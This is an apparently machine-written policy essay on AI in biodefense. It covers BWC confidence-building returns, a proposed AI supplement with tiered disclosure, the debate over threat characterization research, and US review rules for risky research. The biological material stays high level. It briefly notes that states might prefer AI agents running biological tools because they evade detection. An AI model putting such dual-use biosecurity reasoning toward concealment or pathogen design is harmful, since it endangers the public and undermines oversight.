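# Transparency, Oversight and Joint Research in AI-Enabled Biodefense

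## Why defensive biology looks suspicious, and what AI changes

Biodefense is work to detect, prevent or treat disease caused by a biological attack. Most of it looks like ordinary public health. Surveillance teams search for odd clusters of illness, engineers build sensors, masks and air filters, and laboratories develop countermeasures such as vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. AI already speeds up some of this. In early 2020, vaccine researchers waited six weeks after the release of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence for the structure of its spike protein. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that a model could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours.

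Threat characterization is harder to explain to outsiders. It is research into what an attacker's agent could do, and it sometimes involves making or modelling the agent. Governments fund it because defenders can't know whether a vaccine will work without some idea of what an attacker might use against it. Jonathan Tucker's 2004 article *Biological Threat Assessment* described a US center that the Department of Homeland Security had just set up partly for this purpose. Its staff planned to study how terrorists might use genetic engineering and how well existing drugs would work against the resulting agents, which anyone building a weapon would also want to know.

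### What the treaty permits

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, distinguishes lawful from unlawful activity by its purpose. Under Article I, members may not develop, produce or stockpile microbes or toxins in kinds or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A culture of anthrax bacteria that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory can therefore be unlawful in a weapons plant. Article I also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Tucker reports that some legal scholars read this second ban as unconditional, which would mean that nobody could justify building a bomblet as defensive research.

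An advantage of a test of purpose is that it covers even an agent nobody had imagined in 1972, if its maker has no peaceful reason to hold it. But the treaty does not list what a defender may keep or make, and governments have had to set their own limits. When President Nixon gave up the US offensive program in 1969, the memorandum implementing his decision still allowed research into "offensive aspects" where defense required it, without specifying which research that was. Narrower US guidelines from 1975 allowed "vulnerability studies" but, on Tucker's reading, not the creation of new pathogens to assess a threat.

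The BWC has no verification system, so nobody checks where a given country has drawn its line. Its members spent six years negotiating a protocol with mandatory declarations and inspections, but the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft in August 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would compromise classified threat assessment research. Within weeks, journalists had exposed three secret US projects of that kind. Instead of a protocol, the treaty's review conferences ask members to submit a yearly declaration, called a confidence-building measure (CBM), that covers their biodefense programs among other things.

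Talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention continue slowly. The working group responsible had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Its seven subjects include compliance and verification, and the most it can do is send recommendations to a review conference in 2027. In December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

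### One model, seen from two capitals

Suppose a government has a vaccine against a dangerous virus and worries that the virus will change enough to escape it, through evolution or an enemy's engineering. Its scientists use a computer model to predict which changes would matter most, so that they can update the vaccine in advance. This is ordinary research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), describes how researchers used AI models of proteins during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict immune escape and speed up vaccine development.

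Analysts in a rival capital learn of the project from a budget line or a conference talk. They see a neighbor compiling a ranked list of ways to defeat a vaccine, which is also where a weapons designer might start. If the neighbor then stockpiles an updated vaccine, the project looks more suspicious, because an attacker would want to protect its own people first. The analysts can count staff and computers but cannot observe what the list is for. Suspecting a harmless program would waste some money, but trusting a hostile one could leave their country without a defense. So they recommend a modelling program of their own, purely for protection, and the first government soon hears of it and has to make the same guess about them.

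When one state takes steps to defend itself, others feel less safe and respond in kind, which political scientists call a security dilemma. Tucker argues that biology is so prone to it because offensive and defensive research differ largely in intent. Intent is hard to judge, so cautious states react to capabilities instead. Promises do not help much. In 2004 an official at the Department of Homeland Security said that the new center would not enhance pathogens for "what-if" studies, and would consider such work only if validated information suggested that somebody else had already done it. Tucker thought that other countries might still see the work as a cover for offensive research.

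Secrecy makes the first government look more suspicious, but the government has a decent reason to withhold its list. The list shows where the vaccine fails, so publishing it may help an attacker. That makes the list an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

It is less certain how often states behave this way. Tucker could point to a large and visible American build-up, in which the 2005 request for civilian biodefense spending was more than 18 times the 2001 level, but he names no country in his article that began a program in response. The dilemma is a good argument about what a prudent rival would do. The Soviet Union gave everyone reason to be prudent by running a weapons program that worked extensively on engineered pathogens while it was a party to the BWC.

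### How far the tools have come

The models in the example are biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or propose sequences, proteins or genomes. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 tools across 76 countries in the broader category of AI-enabled biological tools. Almost as many were released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together. Biological design tools are strong on single proteins. Researchers have used them to design working enzymes and proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, has also autonomously designed binding proteins that then passed laboratory tests.

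In 2025, the National Academies' *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* concluded that no available tool could design a novel virus, and that no dataset for training such a tool was known to exist. That judgment was out of date by September, when a team working with the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, posted a preprint describing complete virus genomes that an AI model had written. *Science* published the final version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* by King, Driscoll and colleagues, in August 2026.

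The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. The team took Evo, a model trained on DNA much as a chatbot is trained on text, and trained it further on one well-known phage and about 15,000 of its relatives. Evo then produced about 700,000 candidate genomes, according to The New York Times (2026). The researchers picked 285 to build, and 16 of those yielded viable viruses. Some multiplied faster than the natural phage.

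Observers disagree about how new these viruses are. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not involved in the work, told the newspaper that they rely on the same underlying biology as natural species. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, by eukaryote (2026), a pseudonymous blogger with an academic background in phages, more bluntly compares the work to training a language model on many copies of one famous poem, then asking for a similar one. However, King and colleagues found that one of their phages uses a protein from a distant branch of the evolutionary tree to pack its DNA. Both points can be true. AI has now designed working viruses, but they are close to known examples and have a small genome that biologists have studied for most of a century.

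It is also far from being a weapon. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, along with similar viruses of other animals, plants and fungi. Chan and colleagues stress that a dangerous organism needs more than a viable genome, since it would also have to spread, cause disease and get past immunity. They know of no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. A classified program would not publish such work, though, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments often classify the relevant data, particularly on how state actors use AI. The broader term "AI-designed agent" covers any pathogen or toxin whose harmful features an AI model proposed, whether or not anyone has made it.

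### What AI changes for an outside observer

In 2004, the American center's plans called for new buildings on a seven-acre plot at Fort Detrick, Maryland, with laboratories at the two highest levels of biological containment. A foreign intelligence service could observe such a site. Design work can now be done without one, on rented servers, and a data center looks the same from the outside whether it is used to model vaccines or sell advertising.

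Rules for risky research have not caught up with this. In the summer of 2026, the US National Institutes of Health introduced a policy that bars scientists from experiments that would make biological agents more harmful. The agency told The New York Times that the policy does not prohibit computer-based research "unless it involves an entity of concern". That exception is easy to apply to smallpox, but Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said there is no agreed way to judge the danger of a virus that exists only as a model's output.

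However, only the design stage has become invisible. Somebody must still obtain the DNA, grow the agent and test it, and the evidence so far is that AI helps much less with these steps. Chan and colleagues compare two studies. In a randomized trial with 153 participants, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In a set of computer-based tasks, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Neither result is strong evidence about governments, which already employ experts. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give governments a smaller relative gain, but possibly a more consequential one. The physical stage may also become less distinctive. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points to cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for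 researchers and can shorten some work from months to hours.

Attackers and defenders have always drawn on the same knowledge, and with AI they can also use the same tools. A model that predicts immune escape for a vaccine team makes the same predictions for anyone else who runs it. Leaving dangerous pathogens out of a model's training data makes it safer to release, but the National Academies caution that this may also make it worse at designing vaccines. A serious biodefense program would presumably want a model trained on the data that public developers leave out, which to a rival would look like a state building a private pathogen model.

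AI also changes who owns the capability. The BWC binds states, but much of the relevant AI belongs to companies and research institutes or is free to download. In the survey cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the tools rated as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A developer that keeps control of its model can end up making biodefense policy. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, blocked certain viral sequences, and vaccine researchers who wanted to use it for work on mpox needed several weeks to get permission. General-purpose AI widens the private role further, because AI agents can already select and operate some biological tools for their users. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that sophisticated actors, including states, may want such agents partly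 because they leave fewer opportunities for detection. A government can download or rent models without building anything that a foreign observer would recognize as a biodefense facility.

### Four proposals and their ancestry

With no inspectors to settle the matter, a state that wants others to believe in its defensive purpose has to supply the evidence itself. Four proposals would have it do so:

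- publish the research agenda of the biodefense program;
- have outsiders review the riskiest threat characterization studies;
- pledge not to classify work on AI-designed agents;
- develop countermeasures jointly with other countries.

All four have ancestors in the package that Tucker put to the US government in 2004:

- Fuller declarations. The yearly CBM would list every biodefense activity, including classified projects, and leave out only technical details that could help an attacker.
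- International collaboration. The United States would carry out threat assessment together with Canada and the European Union under a formal system, and perhaps one day with Russia.
- Domestic oversight. A board drawn from several departments would review all threat assessment programs for compliance with the treaty, including projects whose existence the government does not acknowledge, and agencies would report classified work to the intelligence committees of Congress.
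- Unilateral restraint. The president would publicly renounce the development of microbes with increased power to cause disease for the purpose of assessing future threats, and would urge other countries to follow.

The match is inexact. Tucker's overseers were officials and legislators with security clearances, who may reassure Congress more than they reassure Moscow or Beijing. His collaboration covered threat assessment itself, which is more sensitive to share than a vaccine project. The last item differs most. Tucker wanted such studies to stop, apart from rare tests against pathogens that other countries had already engineered, whereas a pledge not to classify lets them continue without the secrecy. He considered stopping them perhaps the most effective of the four measures, partly because he doubted that they predict much. Tucker also assumed that developing a pathogen meant growing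 it in a laboratory, where a colleague might notice and report it. A scientist who asks a model for a pathogen's sequence but never makes it may not have developed one.

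## Publishing the research agenda

Publishing the research agenda is a smaller step for governments than the other proposals, because members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have already agreed to a version of it. In 1991 they added a section on biodefense to their yearly confidence-building measure (CBM) returns. *How to submit*, guidance from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's secretariat, sets a deadline of 15 April for returns covering the previous calendar year.

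The CBM is therefore a record of past work and only loosely an agenda. A modelling project that started in January 2026 need not appear in a return until April 2027. In 2025, the National Academies' judgment that no AI tool could design a novel virus went out of date in much less time. To publish an agenda in the ordinary sense, a government would describe its projects before they began. The closest the existing CBM comes to this is an invitation to share "forward looking information" about planned conferences and joint research.

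### What Form A covers

Governments declare their biodefense programs in part 2 of Form A, whose current wording is in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012). Part 2 begins with a yes-or-no question about whether the country runs any biodefense research and development, on its own territory or anywhere under its control. The activities that count include prevention, detection, treatment, decontamination and "studies on pathogenicity and virulence", which would presumably cover most threat characterization.

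A government that answers yes then describes each program. It states the objectives, summarizes the main activities, and gives the total funding and its sources. It reports whether companies, universities or other non-defense facilities do part of the work and, if so, what they do and what share of the funds they receive. It also supplies an organization chart showing every participating facility and who reports to whom.

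The government fills out a separate page for each facility that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to the program. It gives the facility's name and address, and the laboratory floor area in square meters at each of the three higher levels of containment. It reports the number of military and civilian staff and the number of scientists, engineers, technicians and administrators, lists the scientists' disciplines, and estimates the number of contractors. It breaks funding down into research, development, and testing and evaluation, and says whether the defense ministry provides any of it. It also describes the facility's publication policy, lists the papers published in the past 12 months, and briefly describes the work, including the types of microbes and toxins studied and any outdoor aerosol tests.

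For a traditional laboratory, this information is useful, especially over several years. A foreign analyst could notice that the most secure laboratory space had doubled, or that the list of papers was shrinking while the number of scientists grew, and would have good reason to ask why.

The form works much less well for a dozen people in an office who predict immune escape on rented servers. They have no laboratory floor area to report, and it is debatable whether they "study" a virus that they handle only as data. The cloud company that runs their model needs no facility page, since biodefense is a tiny part of its business. The project might appear only as half a sentence about contractors and the words "computational biology" in a list of disciplines. A government could complete the form honestly and still leave out everything a rival wanted to know about the model.

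*Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Stiefel, Essix and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguishes a state's capacity (its facilities, staff and money) from its capability (what its people know how to do) and its intent. Capacity is the easiest to observe, and confidence-building measures are one of the basic ways to do so, but capacity alone does not indicate a weapons program. The modelers in the office have plenty of capability but almost no visible capacity.

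### Who files

Participation is low but rising. At a 2024 meeting of the treaty's working group, the chair said that more than half of the members had filed returns in each of the past four years, and that the number had grown every year since 2017. Daily meeting reports from CBW Events (2024) give a record total of 106 returns for 2023. The 2024 total had also reached 106 by the end of the day the chair spoke, and the chair expected several more. But as of December 2023, 47 members had never submitted a return.

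According to Stiefel and colleagues, only nine countries have filed every year since the system began in 1987: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Regular filing is poor evidence of compliance, because Russia's unbroken record goes back to the last years of the Soviet Union, when its weapons program was still running.

### Why the returns build so little confidence

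The most detailed evidence on this comes from *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The team held 37 interviews with 53 people between May 2023 and January 2024. Of the 53, 38 worked on or with national delegations to the BWC and 15 were independent experts. They came from 24 countries and included the chair of the working group. The team promised not to attribute remarks to anyone. It sorted the material by theme, using 73 codes, and focused mainly on themes that came up in at least ten interviews.

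The team acknowledges that its sample is not representative. About half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered, and most of the countries that took part have filed CBMs for many years. The participants presumably view CBMs more favorably than those who didn't respond, which makes their complaints more telling.

Interviewees worried most about deliberate omission. They thought a state was unlikely to declare anything incriminating, or anything that others could not already find out, and several argued that governments share only what they want to. Some omissions are unintentional, because countries disagree about what counts as biodefense and key terms change meaning in translation. The official who compiles the return also has to find the relevant work across ministries, universities and companies. A guide from the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2015) includes template letters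 for this purpose, with separate versions for the health, agriculture and defense ministries. The official may never learn of classified projects, which is one reason for the separate pledge not to classify work on AI-designed agents.

Delegations told the team that they usually start from the previous year's return and update it. This saves a lot of effort, but a paragraph can easily stay in place for years after the work has changed. The CBM's cover page even has boxes to tick for "nothing new to declare". Such boilerplate is a particular risk with AI, since a program could replace its main model twice in a year without changing its stated objectives.

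Late filing makes the information even more out of date. The secretariat accepts returns at any time of year because a late return is much better than none, but one that arrives in November may describe work from 22 months earlier.

Returns can also be hard to read because governments may file in any of the six official UN languages, and for most of the system's history nobody translated them into the other five. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for manual translation, nearly half of the BWC's annual budget. In March 2024 the secretariat added automated translation to its website, but it works only on public returns because it depends on outside software. Each government decides whether to make its return public or restrict it to other members. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, of which only 31 were public. The other 73 still need a human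 translator or a government willing to run its own translation software.

Even a perfectly translated return may go unread, because no one is responsible for analyzing it. The secretariat, which has four staff and about $2.1 million a year, publishes figures on participation but has no mandate to examine what the returns contain. National governments read selectively, choosing returns from neighbors or countries they already suspect. A United Nations conference paper from 2011 noted that little was known about how states used each other's returns, and the Johns Hopkins interviews suggest that this had barely changed twelve years later. Outside groups have done some of this analysis. Researchers from the University of Hamburg's *CBM Project* have analyzed the data and published annual readers, but outsiders can see only the public returns.

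A reader who finds something odd has no routine way to ask about it. The treaty obliges members to consult one another about concerns, but governments may take a formal request as an accusation. Only a few delegations reported following up informally with another country.

The lack of readers seems the most damaging of these failures because it removes the reason to fix the others. An official who doubts that anyone will read the return has little incentive to press a reluctant ministry for details.

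### What the experts would change

Shearer and colleagues judge each possible change by whether it adds more value than work. They would have the secretariat, a working group of members or civil society analyze the returns centrally, and would create a friendly channel for follow-up questions, well short of an audit. Governments could restrict individual answers and publish the rest, instead of making one choice for the whole return as they do now. Newcomers could begin with a single form and add others in later years. Filing records give this last idea some support, since countries that start tend to continue. Of 128 members that first filed in 2020 or earlier, 88 filed in at least half of the years that followed.

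Some interviewees thought the forms' data on floor area and staff numbers were becoming less useful, because work that once required large-scale production now fits into a small laboratory. They preferred descriptions of research programs, including programs in laboratories below the highest containment level. Stiefel and colleagues reach similar conclusions from a workshop and their own interviews. They propose that the secretariat publish an annual analysis of the submitted forms, and that its budget be raised to $10 million to pay for this and other new duties.

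AI could do some of the reading. Interviewees told the Johns Hopkins team that it could help identify trends and changes from earlier returns, though the team cautioned that there may be too few returns to train a model on. This matters less now that general-purpose models can summarize and compare documents they were not trained on. Governments may also not want a restricted return to pass through a company's servers, but the secretariat could avoid that by running an open model on its own machines. A person would still have to check the output, because a small translation error can make an ordinary vaccine trial look like a treaty violation.

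### What an AI supplement would add

All the members would probably have to agree to new forms. Shearer and colleagues thought that even if the members were willing, there was too little time to write the forms before the 2027 review conference. They suggested that a dedicated group do it between 2028 and 2031, so an official AI section is years away.

A single government can move sooner by attaching extra pages to its own confidence-building measure (CBM) return. Canada (2012) set a precedent for volunteering more than the forms require, with a report to the other members that described its laws, regulations and day-to-day enforcement in more detail than its return did. *Increasing transparency in biodefence*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this as a test case intended to show that states could evaluate compliance without a legally binding verification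 system.

Stiefel and colleagues recommend that governments and the secretariat update the CBM forms to reflect the convergence of biology with AI, but their recommendation does not list specific questions. A short supplement could, for example, cover what each model is for, what sensitive data went into it, whether anyone has built its designs, and who can use it.

The purpose should identify the decision that the model informs and the people who will make it, such as a manufacturer choosing how to update a vaccine. "Supporting national preparedness" is too general, because it would fit any biodefense model and most weapons models too. The supplement would also need a threshold for which models to include, since a modern laboratory uses dozens of AI tools and a complete list would make the important ones hard to find. It might reasonably cover any model that the program has trained on data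 about dangerous pathogens or uses to propose changes to a pathogen or toxin.

Training data matters because a government may put back the dangerous sequences that public developers leave out, and a rival would want to know that. In the supplement, the government could state the category of data and its reason for using it. It would not need to include the data itself, or a description detailed enough to help someone assemble a copy.

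The most informative answer is probably whether anyone has built the designs, because building one moves the project from the computer to the laboratory. The government would report how many designs its scientists built, whether these were harmless fragments or whole agents, where the work took place and who approved it. This part could be mostly tick boxes and numbers, which are quick to fill in and easy to compare from year to year.

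Form A already includes staff numbers, but these are a poor guide to who has access to a trained model. Someone can copy the model in minutes, and a contractor or foreign partner may use it without visiting the facility. So the government would report how many people can run the model, which organizations they belong to, whether AI agents can operate it for them, and whether the program keeps a log.

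The proposer of such a supplement will face suspicion about its motives. In 2022 Russia proposed that members also declare their military biological activities abroad. Several of the Johns Hopkins interviewees considered the proposal politically motivated, and one said the information would be interesting in principle but they could not take the idea seriously coming from Russia. Questions about AI could meet the same reaction if they seemed aimed at the few countries with leading AI companies, or if those countries wrote them to expose everyone else. The proposer could reduce this suspicion by answering its own questions first.

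### One project at three levels of detail

A government need not give every reader the same answers. Under tiered access, it releases information at several levels of detail and opens the sensitive levels only to vetted users. Suppose the vaccine-modelling project from the previous section belongs to a country that has decided to file an AI supplement. Its entry might look like this:

- Public: "The health ministry uses an AI model to predict how a virus may change, so that the manufacturer can update a licensed vaccine in time. The project has 11 staff, all civilians, and cost $3 million last year. It has not made any virus."
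- BWC members: the name of the virus, followed by "The team adapted a published protein model with unpublished results from the national vaccine laboratory. The model runs on rented commercial servers. Fourteen people can use it, three of whom work for the manufacturer. Last year the laboratory made nine of the proposed protein fragments, none of them infectious, to see whether the vaccine still worked against them. A safety board approved this in March."
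- Vetted foreign experts: in a supervised room, and without taking copies, they may read the safety board's decision, the log of who used the model and for what, and a summary of how the laboratory results changed the vaccine.

The model's ranked list of the changes most likely to defeat the vaccine appears at none of these levels.

| | A friend learns | A rival learns | A terrorist learns |
|---|---|---|---|
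| Public entry | That the project exists and which ministry to call | A stated purpose and a rough scale to set against its own intelligence | That the vaccine might one day fail, which is true of many vaccines |
| Members' entry | Which data and tests it could share or avoid duplicating | Specific claims that later evidence could contradict, and the fact that the model contains private data | If the entry leaks, which virus is involved and which laboratory has data worth stealing |
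| Experts' entry | Enough to vouch for the project to others | The best available evidence of purpose, if its own experts are among those admitted, and some idea of where the vaccine is weak | Nothing, unless one of the experts talks |

A weapons program could have published the same public entry, as a skeptical rival will point out. The members' entry is harder to fake because it commits the government to claims that could turn out to be false. If a defector or a stray invoice later showed that the laboratory had made a whole virus, the government would have lied in writing to every other member. The members' entry still proves nothing by itself, and other states would need ways to test it.

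The same detail in a research agenda can reassure one reader and alarm another. A friendly vaccine agency will see "unpublished results from the national vaccine laboratory" as an offer of collaboration, but a rival may read it as an admission that the country is building a private pathogen model. The government could avoid some awkward questions this year by deleting the phrase, but if the rival learned of the data some other way, the omission would look worse than the data.

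For this project, the terrorist's column contains the least. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak gains little from knowing that a ministry employs 11 modelers, and would still have to do the laboratory work. The members' entry carries more risk than its restricted label suggests, because a document that all 189 treaty members can open is likely to leak eventually. The government should therefore reserve that level for details that would be embarrassing or commercially sensitive if made public, but not dangerous. Deciding what is dangerous is a separate and harder problem.

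Rivals would learn more from the second year's entry than from the first because they could compare the two. If the number of users rises from 14 to 60, or the laboratory reports a whole virus instead of fragments, they can ask about that change. The government will know this when it files, so it has a reason to explain the change before anyone asks.

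## Independent review of threat characterization

When a biodefense program reports that it has made a whole virus for the first time, a rival will want to know who approved it and whether that person was free to refuse. In the United States, a senior official in the department that runs the laboratory has usually given the approval. Independent review would give people outside the program a say in the decision, and perhaps final authority over it.

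Which studies review boards should approve depends on an older dispute about whether threat characterization is worth doing. Boards should make the work safe and believable if governments need it, but should refuse most of it if most of it is useless.

### The dispute over laboratory data

Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, argue for this kind of research. Governments use threat assessments to decide which countermeasures to develop first, but these assessments are often unclear or late. Meanwhile, advances in biology keep adding to what an enemy could conceivably do, and no government can prepare for all of it. Petro and Carus therefore want a way to check which threats are real, ideally with laboratory data, and they welcomed the Department of Homeland Security's then-new program for this purpose.

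Tucker had published the opposing case a year earlier. He argued that such studies predict adversaries badly, produce agents and knowledge that can leak, and alarm other states.

Some of the best evidence that defenders need the data comes from the Homeland Security center itself, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC). *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) describes how analysts ranked 28 human pathogens for the first national bioterrorism risk assessment. They tried to support every assertion with published science but found that some things experts accepted as true had no published basis, and these gaps became research questions. In one case, the work revealed a threat to the water supply that the government could address by revising existing standards without publicizing the reason.

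Okutani's history also contains good evidence for Tucker's position. By 1969 the United States had spent more than two decades studying biological attack, but it had only two vaccines, against anthrax and tularemia, that it considered both safe and effective. The one successful vaccine it produced during the Second World War, in a joint project with Canada, protected cattle against rinderpest. Nobody asked to study that virus as a weapon until the main problems of defense were solved. The comparison is imperfect because the program was trying to build weapons for much of that time, but knowing how to attack with a disease evidently does not produce a vaccine against it. Tucker would rather have spent the money on drugs that work against many agents, and on the capacity to develop a countermeasure within weeks or months of detecting a new agent.

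AI strengthens both positions. It adds candidate threats much faster than anyone can test them, and most will not work, just as most of the Evo phage genomes that researchers built did not. A defender who ranks threats by a model's output alone will prepare for many that could never exist, so laboratory data becomes more valuable. But AI also speeds up vaccine design, which makes Tucker's plan to wait for a real agent and respond quickly more practical than it was in 2004. His plan still depends on testing and manufacturing, where AI has helped less.

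Tucker criticizes prediction because analysts expect an adversary to approach a technical problem as they would themselves, an error known as mirror-imaging. In 1942, American scientists knew little about German or Japanese biological weapons programs and assumed that the enemy had already done whatever they themselves found feasible. Germany had no such program. Japan was dropping plague-infested fleas, not working on the anthrax bombs that the Americans feared. By the end of the war, the US program had cost $44 million, about $500 million in 2006 dollars.

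Petro and Carus could answer that these failures came from guesswork, which laboratory data should correct, but such data can correct only some of them. An experiment may rule out an agent by showing that it would not survive in the air, but it cannot show whether anyone would choose to use it. The NBACC assessment therefore ran its model twice, once with intelligence about terrorists and once on the assumption that they could obtain any of the agents. Governments can also err by doing too little threat characterization. The United States did very little in the 1970s and 1980s, while the Soviet Union was applying genetic engineering to weapons.

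AI weakens Tucker's complaint somewhat. A model can propose options that a country's own scientists would never have considered, and an adversary using the same public model may well get similar suggestions. Assuming that the adversary thinks as you do is then less of a mistake, although the model still cannot predict which option they will pick.

Tucker worried less about burglars stealing pathogens than about trusted insiders leaking them, since a culture fits in a small plastic vial. By June 2004, more than 300 US facilities and 11,000 people had permission to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. He thought the anthrax letters of 2001 pointed to someone with experience inside the biodefense system, and the FBI later concluded that they were sent by an Army biodefense scientist, who died before any trial. Supporters of the research rely on vetting. The government estimated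 that NBACC would eventually employ about 120 people, more than 95% of them with top-secret clearances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007). Vetting reduces the risk, but the scientist the FBI identified also had authorized access.

Some AI-enabled threat characterization is done entirely on computers, so no pathogen can escape at that stage. However, a file is easier to steal than a vial, and the owner may never notice because the original stays in place. The thief still has to turn the design into an organism, so a stolen file is much less useful than a stolen culture to a terrorist, but perhaps nearly as useful to a state with good laboratories.

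The three secret projects that journalists exposed in 2001 show how such work can cause alarm. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified Russian strain of anthrax to see whether the American vaccine worked against it. A CIA contractor set out to rebuild and test a Soviet-designed bomblet. Another Pentagon agency tried to build a mock production plant from off-the-shelf equipment. All three projects had a defensive rationale, and the United States had left them out of its CBM returns. Tucker remarks that if Iran had done the same in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of violating the BWC.

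Petro and Carus largely accept this point. The Congressional Research Service cites them as saying that foreign observers may distrust even lawful research, and quotes their conclusion that any such program "will likely require strict administrative guidelines and procedures". AI strengthens this premise of Tucker's more than his others, because rivals cannot see design work and have to guess at it. The approval procedure becomes one of the few things a government can show them.

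Both sides therefore want review. They also agree on some of the cases, since Tucker would let the president authorize tests against a pathogen that another country had already engineered. AI-designed agents do not clearly fit that exception, because an agent may not have been made yet even though anyone with the same model could propose it.

### How the United States reviews its own program

A 1975 memorandum by Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, set out guidelines on permitted research. They listed masks, filters, detectors and decontamination systems, along with vulnerability studies. The program stayed roughly within these guidelines for about two decades. In 1989 the Army described developing a more virulent strain as "specifically prohibited under any circumstance". The program also sent detailed annual reports to Congress.

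In the late 1990s the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began secret studies that, in Tucker's judgment, clearly exceeded Scowcroft's limits. They did not tell Congress, and some of the work went on without the National Security Council staff's full knowledge. By 2004 the Defense Department had a Compliance Review Group that checked its biodefense programs against the treaty. But the group did not answer to the National Security Council or the State Department, which takes the lead on interpreting arms control treaties. Tucker feared that lawyers would come under pressure to find loopholes when their own agency's budget was at stake.

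Homeland Security set up a group of the same name in 2005. Okutani describes its procedure in detail. The leader of each project writes a summary explaining why the work is necessary and answers a checklist of 22 questions. Seven of them concern dangerous outcomes, such as making a vaccine less effective, and one asks whether the project consists of paper studies or modelling without laboratory work. A compliance office, separate from the research managers, then sorts the projects into three categories:

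- Projects that raise no concern get two or three paragraphs in a briefing book.
- Projects that might look suspicious, for example because they produce data on a critical vulnerability, also get a briefing at the group's meeting.
- Projects that involve a listed dangerous outcome, or agents and equipment that could raise questions about intent, need the members' signatures.

The middle category is worth copying because it covers how a project will look to outsiders, even when the project is plainly legal. A model that ranks ways to defeat a vaccine would probably belong there. The group may not have had much time for this category, though, since by July 2007 it had reviewed hundreds of projects in four meetings.

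The group was also judging its own department, since the deputy secretary of Homeland Security chaired it and the secretary settled any disagreement. Outsiders had narrower roles. Battelle, the contractor that runs NBACC, created a scientific council to look at all of the center's projects, but did not announce the members' names or give them authority to recommend changes. A National Academies committee examined the risk assessment's method but not its findings. The White House formed an interagency review group in 2007 without publishing its membership or procedures.

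The government also had a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on legitimate research that could be misused. Its mandate excluded government projects classified from the start. Independent scientists could therefore advise on open research, or comment privately on secret projects, but had no power to stop one.

### The 2025 order and what followed

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might make pathogens more dangerous. They suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued permanent rules, the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. The policy applies to every federal agency that funds such work, and the National Institutes of Health introduced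 it to its grantees that summer.

The policy ends funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to a vaccine, when they could have serious consequences for society. Research that could have such an outcome needs a recommendation from a single "independent third-party review body". The body has 90 days to review a proposal, or 30 if an agency obtains a fast review because the work is critical to national security. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly every year. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work raised no concern.

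However, the funding agencies themselves create this body, and it can only make recommendations. They had until 18 October 2026 to set it up, and the 2025 suspension continues until the body and the agencies' guidance are in place.

For threat characterization, the policy's scope matters more than its timetable. It covers federal laboratories and those that contractors run for the government, so NBACC appears to fall within it. But it has no provision for classified projects, and it is unclear whether the review body would see them. At face value, it also rules out much of what Petro and Carus defended, since testing a drug against a resistant strain may first require making one. Reviewers may weigh the benefit to countermeasures, so the policy's effect depends heavily on how they interpret it. According to 虎嗅网, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls,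 thinks it could prove either too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told CIDRAP that the government should invest in doing such research safely rather than risk banning it (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

AI-designed agents expose a gap in the United States Government policy, which exempts computer-based research even though it counts information hazards among the harms that can make research dangerous. A list of ways to defeat a vaccine could therefore trigger a review if it came from laboratory experiments, but not if it came from a model. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor such work, but monitoring is much weaker than review.

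The other gap is in the list of outcomes, which closely follows the seven questions about dangerous outcomes on Homeland Security's old checklist. The checklist covered generating any novel pathogen, but the new list mentions only eradicated or extinct ones. If scientists made an AI-designed agent unlike anything in nature, reviewers would have to fit it under another heading.

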